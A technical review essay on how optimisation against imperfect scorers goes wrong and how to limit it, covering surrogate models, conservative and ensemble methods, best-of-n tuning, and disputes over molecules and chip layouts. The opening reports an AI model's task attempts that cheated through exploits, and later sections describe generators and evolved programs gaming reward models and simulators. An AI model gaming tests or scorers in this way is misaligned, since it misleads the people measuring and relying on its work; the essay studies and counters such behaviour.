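Whether exploits count as successes can change a measurement of progress more than actual progress does. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts that cheated count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

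The second figure is at least 24 times the first, even though both come from the same attempts by the same model. METR considers neither robust and regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with work it did not do. But a model that exploits a loophole may have been able to solve the task honestly and simply found the exploit easier, so counting the exploit as a failure can be wrong too. Measuring what the model could have done without cheating requires closing the loophole and running the task again.

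The same choice affects charts of evolutionary searches. If a search reaches 80 with legitimate programs and then jumps to 95 through an exploit, deleting the exploit afterwards restores the score of 80 but doesn't show what the search would have reached if it had used the rest of its budget on legitimate programs.

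## What happens when designs are optimised against a predictive model?

A computer can verify AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying matrices in 0.7 milliseconds. Physical designs take far longer to score, too long for a search that needs thousands of scores. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives about four days for testing a battery-charging schedule on real cells, about ten hours for simulating a small optical cavity, and 11 to 27 hours for simulating congestion control in a large data centre.

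Engineers therefore fit a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts the measurement, to designs they have already measured, and the search uses the surrogate's predictions instead of new measurements. As the search moves further from the measured designs to find better ones, the data constrain the predictions less, and the search tends to select designs whose predictions are too high. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes the same drift in aircraft design, where an optimiser tends to select shapes that are rare or absent in the training data because prediction errors make them look better than they are.

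Liu and colleagues demonstrate it with green fluorescent protein, for which other researchers had measured the brightness of many mutated versions. They trained a surrogate on sequences close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search over a wider range. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Researchers usually record these measurements as base-10 logarithms, with the natural protein at about 3.7. If that is the scale here, the selected proteins were predicted to be about eighty times as bright as the natural one but were only about a sixth as bright.

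Most mutations damage a protein, so the sequences furthest from the data tend to be both the worst and the hardest to predict. Without this link between error and quality, prediction errors would not explain the fall.

### A surrogate that is accurate on every past design

Suppose a design has one adjustable dimension x and a true quality of 4x − x². All past designs have x values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an engineer fits a straight line to them. The best line is 3x + 1/6, which is off by at most 0.17 within that range.

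| x | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best past design) | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0 |

The search improves on the past designs until x = 2, then loses those gains, while the prediction keeps rising throughout. Testing the model on held-out past designs would not have warned the engineer, because those designs also lie between 0 and 1. Searching only within that range would have been safe, but the best design is outside it.

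### Lowering predictions away from the data

In *offline model-based optimisation*, the engineer has a fixed set of measured designs and can make no new measurements during the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed training the surrogate to be pessimistic about the designs that a search would reach:

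1. Take a past design and move it uphill on the current surrogate, in 50 small steps.
2. Adjust the surrogate so that it predicts less at the design this reaches and more at past designs, while still fitting the measurements.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training.
4. Start from the best past design and take 50 steps uphill on the finished surrogate.

Using the same number of steps in training and in the search keeps the search within the region where the surrogate has learned to be pessimistic. The training minimises

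α·(average prediction at the designs reached − average prediction at past designs) + ½·(average squared error on past designs),

where a larger α makes the surrogate more conservative.

If the uphill steps move every design by one unit, the slope of the fitted straight line becomes 3 − 12α. With α = 1/12, the slope falls from 3 to 2, and the average prediction for the moved designs falls from 4.67 to 3.67, which is exactly their average true quality. With α = 1/4, the line is flat, so the search has no uphill direction to follow.

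Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the smoothness of both functions and how the network trains, a large enough α stops the surrogate from overrating the designs reached, on average over all starting points. The search, however, starts from the best past design. In the example with α = 1/12, moving that design from x = 1 to x = 2 gives a prediction of 4.67, but the true quality is only 4. The proof allows for this with an extra error term that grows with the distance between the chosen design and those reached from other starting points.

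A suitable α depends on the scale of the measurements, so the researchers instead limited how far the average prediction for designs the search reached could exceed the average for past designs. They used one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete tasks.

The conservative method had an average normalised score of 0.985 across seven tasks, which included designing DNA sequences, superconducting materials and the body shapes of simulated robots. Ordinary gradient ascent averaged 0.750 on a single surrogate and 0.852 on the average of several. The benefit depended on the task. When designing a four-legged robot, ordinary ascent reached 0.293, well below the best past design's 0.565. On the three sequence tasks, ordinary ascent did about as well as the conservative method, and on one of them it scored higher (0.977 compared with 0.945). Conservatism evidently helps most on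 tasks where ordinary ascent does badly. In the two tasks plotted for stability, the conservative designs also lost less quality as the number of ascent steps increased.

The evaluation was lenient because each method proposed 128 designs and the headline score was the true quality of the best one, so the other 127 could fail without lowering the score. For three of the seven tasks, another learned model supplied the "true quality". Those results have the same weakness as the experiments in which Gao and colleagues used one reward model to judge another.

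Later methods are designed to reduce these losses by being cautious. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) divides them into two families. The first still fits a surrogate and searches it, but trains it differently, for example to rank designs instead of predicting exact values. The second learns to produce designs directly from a requested score, but still has to extrapolate when that score is beyond any in the data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still includes conservative models among its nine baselines, along with a method that uses a diffusion model to move proposals back towards the data.

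The glider study used a simpler rule that stops its optimiser from selecting a wing shape whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule is easy to inspect, but it limits movement away from the data equally in every direction, including any that would lead to a real improvement.

### Janus: measure a design before building on it

If the budget allows some real measurements during the search, they can be used to correct the surrogate's errors. Janus adds a second population of programs to an AlphaEvolve-style search. The programs in the first population are candidate designs, and those in the second are scorers that take little compute to run.

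A language model writes each scorer from a description of the problem, and Janus fits the scorer's adjustable numbers, such as thresholds, to the real measurements so far. A language model that knows something about networking can build in the abrupt change from light traffic to congestion, which a general-purpose surrogate would have to learn from data. In a small test, Liu and colleagues gave one of these scorers and five standard types of model the same 12 network simulations. Each then predicted the number of simultaneous senders at which packet loss would begin in eight new settings. The scorer missed by an average of 0.5 positions on the list of tested sender counts, and the best standard model missed by 2.1.

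The main loop works as follows:

1. The language model edits a design that has already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several scorers predict the new design's quality and its chance of being valid. Janus chooses the scorers with the best record on similar designs.
3. The design waits in a pool, where it cannot become a parent.
4. At intervals, Janus ranks the pool and sends one design for real evaluation.
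5. Janus then discards the prediction. A valid design joins the population with its measured score, and an invalid one does not.
6. The result raises or lowers the credit of the scorers that recommended the design. After each batch of results, Janus refits the leading scorers and rescores the pool.

The ranking in step 4 uses

w₁·p·s + w₂·p·σ + w₃·η,

where p is the predicted chance that the design is valid, s its predicted quality, σ the uncertainty of that prediction and η the design's distance from the groups already in the population. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance. Some evaluations therefore go to designs that the scorers are unsure about, and Janus periodically sends an unranked design to the real evaluator in case all of the scorers share a blind spot.

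Because scorers are used to pick the best designs, Janus also selects them mainly for how well they place the best measured designs in their top few, and less for how well they rank the whole archive.

Under this arrangement, a design that the scorers overrate wastes one real evaluation and is dropped before it can pass on its flaw. In an archive that stores unverified scores, such designs pass their flaws to dozens of descendants.

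#### Results on five tasks

The baseline was the same kind of search with the same starting program and evaluation budget, but without the evolving scorers. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Baseline | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
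| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1%. The two largest reductions come from tasks where the baseline needed fewer than 30 evaluations, and each method had only three runs per task, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, Janus was ahead on all five tasks, and its final designs were also better on average.

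The scorers improved during the search. On 40 later candidates that neither the original nor the evolved battery scorer had been fitted to, a measure of how well the top three were ranked (1 is perfect) rose from 0.69 to 0.97. For the network queue, it rose from 0 to 0.69.

A poor surrogate can be worse than none. A standard Gaussian process, which predicted quality from a numerical summary of each program's code, did worse than the baseline on four of the five tasks. Because this method also used real evaluations, prediction errors could not put false scores into the population, but they could cause the search to use up its budget on the wrong designs.

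Liu and colleagues also tested Janus with parts removed on two tasks. Freezing the scorers cut the final improvement from 656% to 430% on the optical task and from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network queue. Using a single scorer cut the optical improvement further, to 341%. The full system's results on that task had a standard deviation of about 120 percentage points, so the order of the weaker versions is uncertain. With an older language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus was behind the baseline on average over the battery run and overtook it only later.

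Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation as the baseline. The extra tokens hardly matter when an evaluation takes days, but they could cancel the saving when it takes seconds.

All five "real" evaluators were simulations, most of them much smaller than the tests an engineer would run before deployment. The battery evaluator, for instance, simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then uses another predictive model to estimate the battery's lifetime. If a charging schedule exploited a flaw in that calculation, Janus would accept the result as valid. The experiments show that Janus needs fewer calls to these evaluators, but not whether the evaluators are accurate.

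### How much to search between measurements

A surrogate allows thousands of cheap queries between one measurement and the next, so the engineer has to decide how many to use. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, tested this with a language model that proposes designs and a Gaussian process that scores them. For each design x, the process gives a predicted quality μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One of their selection rules picks the design with the highest

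μ(x) + √β·σ(x),

where β sets how much uncertainty counts in a design's favour.

This is the reverse of the conservative approach, which marks down designs far from the data. Caution helps in offline optimisation because an overrated design is the final product. When a measurement follows immediately, an overrated design uses up one experiment and provides data where the surrogate was wrong. The uncertainty estimate still has to be reasonable. If the surrogate is wrong far from its data but its estimated uncertainty there is low, this rule will rarely explore that region.

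In the first test, the designs were programs that train a small language model for five minutes, judged by the trained model's prediction error on new text. Scoring 64 candidate programs before each training run led to a lower final error than scoring 16. Choosing by predicted quality alone worked well early on but levelled off at a higher error than the rules that also accounted for uncertainty.

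In the second test, the system looked for molecules that do well on two scores at once. More search helped most when the number of proposals and the number scored by the surrogate grew together. Proposing and scoring 64 molecules per round gave the best final results, while proposing 64 and scoring only 32 did worse. The effect of more search also depended on the selection rule. Selecting by a simple average of the two predicted scores worked better at small budgets, but its results stagnated or declined as the budget grew. A rule that rewards expected improvements to the whole set of best trade-offs overtook it and kept improving. This pattern would be expected if maximising the average harder increasingly selected prediction errors, but Yu and colleagues instead attribute it to the random variation that a small pool adds to each choice.

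For antibody sequences, the number of proposals per measurement ranged from 36 to 300. The smallest pool usually gave the worst final result, but the largest was not always best, with 150 proposals doing best for three targets and 300 for the other two. The differences may be due to chance, or the larger pools may have contained more designs that the surrogate overrated.

These tests don't show a general turning point like the ones Gao and colleagues found for fixed reward models. That is unsurprising, because the surrogate learned from a new measurement after every round and the largest budgets were modest. The molecule and antibody measurements came from simulators and a neural network, so none of these results includes a laboratory test.

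### The dispute over generated molecules

Chemists have a particular reason to want laboratory tests, because docking programs, a common scorer in drug design, can favour molecules that would make poor drugs. These programs estimate how tightly a molecule fits a protein. According to *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), greasy molecules with many carbon atoms tend to get good docking scores even though they dissolve poorly and bind to many different proteins. When the paper's system, Saturn, optimised docking alone, it needed 10,000 evaluations to match the best scores that four other methods had reached with 400,000. It did so by exploiting this weakness in the scorer, and its best-scoring molecules were heavy, greasy and unlike typical drugs.

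Whether searches also exploit learned models of drug activity is more contested. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, warned that standard measures miss some failures of molecule generators. Their experiment used three models that all predict the probability that a molecule is active against the same protein:

- The *optimisation model* learned from one half of the data, and its score guided the search.
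- The *model control* learned from the same half but had no part in the search.
- The *data control* learned from the other half.

The optimisation score climbed well above the two control scores. All three should have risen together if the search were finding active molecules, so the gap suggested that the search was exploiting peculiarities of one model and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the divergence on three protein targets with three search algorithms, running each ten times, but disputed its cause. They then examined an external test set of molecules that no search had generated. The molecules that the optimisation model scored highest already resembled its own half of the data more than the other half. The models' scores for high-scoring molecules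 also differed before any optimisation began. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021), the preprint of the same work, attributes the divergence to the predictive models and reports that it largely disappears with better-suited ones.

The winner's curse helps explain why both sides can be right. Suppose two models each predict a molecule's true activity plus an independent error, and the activity and both errors each have a standard deviation of 1. Molecules that score 2 on the first model average 1 on the second, and those that score 4 average 2. This gap exists without any search, and it widens as a search reaches higher scores. A gap between two models therefore doesn't prove that the search has found a systematic flaw.

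A fairer comparison is between generated molecules and untouched molecules with the same optimisation score. If both groups have equally low control scores, selection explains the gap, and the remedy is a better model. If the generated molecules do worse, the search has moved into a region where the model is less reliable than usual. The reply by Langevin and colleagues makes the first explanation more plausible for these datasets. Under either explanation, a user who trusts the optimisation model's high scores will be disappointed. Because the controls are themselves predictive models, the experiment can't establish how many of the molecules are active.

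Laboratory tests of designed proteins give some idea of the risk. BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, guided by AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Ding (2026) notes in *Scaling Science* that when the BindCraft researchers screened candidates with the later AlphaFold3, they found a substantial proportion of false positives, which were revealed by physical tests rather than by a second model.

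### The dispute over chip layouts

There was a similar argument in chip design about a proxy calculated by formula. A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and their positions affect the finished chip's speed, power use and area. Measuring those properties requires a long run of design software. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a reinforcement-learning system to place the blocks using a *proxy cost*, which is quick to compute and combines estimates of wire length, congestion and crowding. They reported layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

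In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the method and found that the proxy cost correlated poorly with the final measurements. If that held generally, a search could keep lowering the proxy cost with little effect on the chip.

Google's reply came from Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They argued that the critics had skipped the system's pre-training, used much less computation and stopped training too early. On the proxy itself, they made three points:

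- The critics' own data showed weak but positive correlations with every final measurement except the area of the small logic cells, which Google's method treats as a constraint and does not try to reduce.
- The critics included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of their results.
- The correlations came from a single design in an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process.

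The correlation depends a good deal on the cut-off. For the noisy scorer in the earlier example, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.71 over all candidates, but only 0.38 among the best-scoring tenth and 0.30 among the best-scoring hundredth. A proxy can therefore be useful even if its correlation with true quality is low among good layouts. But a search must eventually choose between good layouts, so the critics' narrower range is relevant to whether further search is worthwhile.

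Google has also used the method's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. The layouts were therefore good enough to manufacture, but engineers chose and refined them with full design software, so their use is little evidence of how well the proxy cost ranks layouts of similar quality. Based on the exchange, the proxy seems noisy, but there is no clear evidence that lowering it further makes chips worse. A direct test would be to run the full design software on layouts of modern designs produced with different amounts of search, and publish the results alongside the proxy costs.

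### Exploits of simulated physics

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into these problems decades before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose simulations surprised them. In one, programs evolved to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored better for putting less force on the plane. Some applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as nearly zero, so they got a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. In another, the researcher wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving quickly, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. The physics in that simulation was correct, but the researcher had defined speed poorly. Because the collection is made up of memorable anecdotes,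 it can't show how often such exploits occur.

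## When should the search stop, or trust the top score less?

Conservative surrogates change the scorer. A user who can't change the scorer can still draw fewer candidates, choose the top-scoring one less often, or lower the scores that seem least reliable before choosing.

### Stopping at the turning point

If quality rises and then falls as the search grows, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find it. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

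1. Draw a calibration set of candidates, and record each one's proxy score and true quality.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1, and let r(u) be the true quality at that rank.
3. Find the n that solves ∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, and round it to a whole number.

The left-hand side is the rate at which expected quality changes with n. The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below, and the positive and negative parts have equal total weight. More draws therefore help as long as the candidates above that rank are better, on a weighted average, than those below it. At eighty draws, the comparison is between the top 1.2% of candidates and the rest. Quality sometimes falls before it rises, so the solution can also be a minimum, and the user should check the quality on either side of it.

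Step 1 needs true-quality labels, such as from experts or a judge that is too expensive to use on every candidate. The labels also have to cover the top of the ranking. With the exploitable scorer from the earlier example, where one draw in 1,000 is an exploit, quality peaks at about eighty draws. But a calibration set of 1,000 random candidates has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, in which case HedgeTune would recommend as many draws as the user can run. It is safer to score many more candidates automatically and use a good share of the labels on the highest-ranked ones. Of 10,000 candidates, about ten would be exploits, and they would rank highest.

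The calibration applies only to the generator that produced the calibration set, though Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time step. If a revised prompt makes exploits ten times as common, the best number of draws falls from about 80 to 13. The best number can also differ between prompts, in which case a single setting will be too high for some and too low for others.

### Softer selection

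Soft best-of-n, which had mixed results in robot control, draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring high scores. HedgeTune applies it to ranks, making a candidate's chance of selection proportional to e^(λu), where u is its rank and is higher for better scores. It raises λ as long as better-ranked candidates tend to have higher true quality, weighting each candidate by its chance of selection.

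Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one candidate plus a random number of extra ones, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The number of extra candidates follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The method approximates an ideal distribution that reaches a given average score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the generator. Nobody can sample from the ideal distribution directly, because this would require a sum over every possible text. When scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the ideal for the same average score. The mean μ can also take any value, so the average number of draws can be 1.5, for example.

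For large pools, soft best-of-n approaches the same ideal distribution, so the two methods and ordinary best-of-n can all be tuned to give nearly the same result. With the exploitable scorer, soft selection from 10,000 candidates with λ = 80 gives an expected quality of about 2.1, compared with −2.00 for always taking the top candidate. But taking the best of 80 draws also gives about 2.1, so soft selection is useful mainly when the candidates already exist. Converting scores to ranks also matters, because if exploits score 10 and the user applies λ = 1 to the raw scores, soft selection still picks an exploit about 93% of the time.

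The experiments fit this pattern. In the test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues built a defect into the scorer by reversing the ranking only among the top 5% of responses. Soft selection with the best λ then beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly fifty draws onwards. That gain is over best-of-n at the same number of draws, not over best-of-n stopped at its peak.

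They also tested learned scorers with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger gold model. Each scorer ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as the pool grew, a tuned λ kept it at about its peak. Where higher scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which ignores the scores and picks a response at random.

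### Limiting how far selection can go

Another approach limits how much selection can raise the probability of any output, however many candidates the user draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method from an analysis of coverage, which has a different meaning here than it does for pass@k. The coverage coefficient C is how many times more likely an ideal selection method is to produce an output than the generator is, averaged over the outputs the ideal method returns. If a generator is right with probability p and the ideal method returns only its correct answers, C is 1/p.

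Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee an average quality within ¼√(Cε²) of the ideal method's. If C is 100 and ε is 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, this shortfall is 0.125. This is because a scorer can have a small average error on ordinary outputs and still have large errors on the rare outputs that the ideal method would return.

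Best-of-n cannot always reach this limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on its shortfall is

C/n + ε√n.

With more draws, the C/n term shrinks because a good response is more likely to be among them, while the ε√n term grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw. For the exploitable scorer with exploits that score 10, ε² is 0.144, so the average overestimate at a thousand draws can be at most 12, and it is actually 7.6.

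Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues show that on some problems, no choice of n gives best-of-n a better dependence on ε. On those problems, dividing the scorer's typical error by ten divides the shortfall by only about 4.6, whereas the best possible method would divide it by ten.

#### The pessimistic method

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a setting β that is separate from the number of draws:

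1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average excess over c is β, counting every candidate below c as zero.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each one with probability (s − c)/(R − c), where s is its score and R the highest possible score. Candidates below the cut-off have no chance.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary draw.

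The method can make an output at most (R − c)/β times as likely as before, a ratio that does not grow with N. With β = ε/√C, the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. Achieving this takes on the order of √C/ε draws, or 200 with the figures above. More draws cannot push quality below the guaranteed level, but quality that starts above it may still fall.

With the exploitable scorer and exploits that score 10, the best β is about 0.09. An exploit then becomes about a hundred times as likely and is selected roughly 10% of the time, and expected quality settles at about 1.5 for any large N. That is much better than the −2.00 of best-of-10,000 but worse than the 2.09 of best-of-n stopped at its peak, because the cap means the method often returns good candidates instead of the best ones.

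Choosing β also requires knowing C and ε, which users rarely do, so in practice this method needs true-quality labels as well. Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case in their experiments. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to single answers, using up to 8,192 draws.

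| Scorer | GSM8K: pessimistic | GSM8K: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +14.3 | +7.6 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +24.5 | +25.4 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +21.1 | +16.2 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, most clearly with the weakest scorer on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than a single answer. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but not n. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks hide the pessimistic method's advantage, since their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal on such tasks.

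### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The methods so far treat all candidates with the same score alike. If the user also has an estimate of each score's uncertainty, the loop can subtract k times that estimate from the score before choosing the winner.

Suppose two scorers rate four candidates. The mean is the combined score, and half the difference between the ratings is the uncertainty.

| Candidate | Ratings | Mean | Uncertainty | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 6 |
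|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | −11 |
| B | 7.5 and 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 6.2 and 5.8 | 6 | 0.2 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| D | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Winner | | | | A | B | C | D |

Candidate A wins without a penalty, B wins once k exceeds 0.25, C once it exceeds 0.625, and D once it exceeds 5. The ratings alone don't show which k is right. A small penalty rejects A, which is right if A exploits a flaw in the more generous scorer but wrong if A is a real breakthrough that the other scorer underrates. A very large penalty selects D, the worst candidate by mean rating, just because the scorers agree about it.

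#### Ensembles of scorers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, carried out the first study of scorer ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

- The *mean* averages the five scores.
- The *worst case* takes the lowest. In the example with two scorers, this is the same as k = 1.
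- The *uncertainty-weighted* score subtracts a multiple of the variance of the five scores from their mean.

One ensemble member that scores a candidate too high can still inflate the mean score, but not the lowest score, which the worst-case rule uses. That rule has no setting to tune, but it can reject a good candidate because one member scores it too low.

With 44-million-parameter scorers and up to 12,500 draws, the answers chosen by each of the three ensembles ended up scoring about 30% higher on the gold model than those chosen by the average single scorer. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters, the gain was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, selecting by the mean score still led to overoptimization, but selecting by the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score did not. Ensembles of four scorers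 did about as well as ensembles of five. Most reasonable penalty weights worked for the uncertainty-weighted score, so it may need less tuning than HedgeTune.

Averaging several scorers reduces only the error that differs between them. In the earlier example, the noisy scorer reached a true quality of 2.29 after a thousand draws, while an exact scorer reached 3.24. The average of five such noisy scorers with independent errors would reach 2.96. If half of the error variance were common to all five, their average would reach only 2.56, and even averaging an unlimited number of them would raise that only to 2.65.

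#### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each one. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

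The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary of a Reddit post to one from the generator without selection.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less in its overview of related work. Some put several small scoring layers on one shared network, some give each member a small set of extra weights, and others average the weights of several trained models into one. The members usually share the same pretraining, so the results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they will also share more errors.

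Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train generators against the ensembles, which changes the outputs more than best-of-n does. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training, roughly half of the generator's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so neither a worst-case rule nor a penalty for disagreement would have prevented them.

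If five engineers each fit the straight-line surrogate from the previous section to a large sample of past designs with x between 0 and 1, all five will predict a score of about 12 at x = 4, where the true quality is 0. They agree only because they all assume the line continues beyond the data. The neural networks in an ensemble can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction too.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues report that conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. However, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model that measured quality had also labelled the scorers' training data, so any bias the scorers learned from that model did not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the assistant and the Reddit summaries, and compared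 the outputs directly with the human data.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Since scorers can agree on candidates that none of them can judge, it may be better to measure how unfamiliar a candidate is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model:

1. Run ordinary responses from the generator through the first ten layers of the reward model, and record the output, a list of numbers that represents each text.
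2. Train a small second network to predict those numbers from the text. This needs prompts but no quality labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the second network's prediction error. It should be small for familiar kinds of text and larger for unusual ones.
4. Put the scores and errors on a common scale, subtract λ times the error from each score, and choose the highest result.

Measuring the error takes about as much compute as scoring the candidate. The researchers trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K's grade-school problems, then tested it on those problems, on harder math problems and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the responses. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

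| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: 512 draws | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: 512 draws | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty almost removed the decline and also raised the peak, which stopping early cannot do. On the other two benchmarks, using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar response worked better than using the score at all, which is a reason to distrust the scorer there. On BigBench-Hard, combining the penalty with the score still lost 7.5 points between its peak and 512 draws.

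The penalty may work partly by detecting bad formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer in a set format. In one example, the scorer ranked a wrong response that ignored the format first out of a thousand, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty can also filter out correct answers in the wrong format. A simple format check would catch those answers too, and their results do not separate detecting bad formatting from detecting subtler exploits.

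The method's results also depend on its settings. On GSM8K with 512 draws, accuracy rose from 72.5% at λ = 0.2 to 81.0% at λ = 0.8. When the second network predicted the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate second network made better predictions but slightly worse selections, probably because it also learned to reproduce unusual responses.

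Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model where the scorer is exact on familiar features and wrong only on unfamiliar ones. They criticise Huang and colleagues' method as too conservative because it restricts every departure from the generator, even where the scorer is unlikely to be wrong. Caution can be too conservative in a similar way, because it penalises responses for being unusual even when their scores are correct.

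That is a problem for any search meant to find something unusual. The method's name plays on *curiosity*, a reinforcement learning technique that adds the same kind of prediction error to the reward so that an agent explores situations it has not encountered. As with surrogates, a penalty for unfamiliarity makes sense if the user will act on the winner directly, and a bonus makes sense if the user will measure it first. When an exact certificate is available, no penalty is needed, because an unfamiliar construction that passes the check is as good as a familiar one.

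### Which errors each method can handle

| Method | Random errors | Errors on unfamiliar candidates | Systematic errors on familiar candidates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early or soft selection | No benefit | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the overrated candidates are rare | True-quality labels |
| Pessimistic sampling | No benefit | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the overrated candidates are rare | True-quality labels to choose β |
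| Averaging several scorers | Reduces errors that differ between scorers | Helps if the scorers disagree | No benefit if all scorers share the error | Several scorers |
| Worst-case score or disagreement penalty | Reduces errors that differ between scorers | Helps more if the scorers disagree | No benefit if all scorers share the error | Several scorers, and a weight for the penalty |
| Caution | Little benefit | Marks them down directly | No benefit | Ordinary responses, a second network and a value for λ |

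With purely random errors like the noisy scorer's, stopping early only gives up quality, and averaging several scorers is the better remedy.

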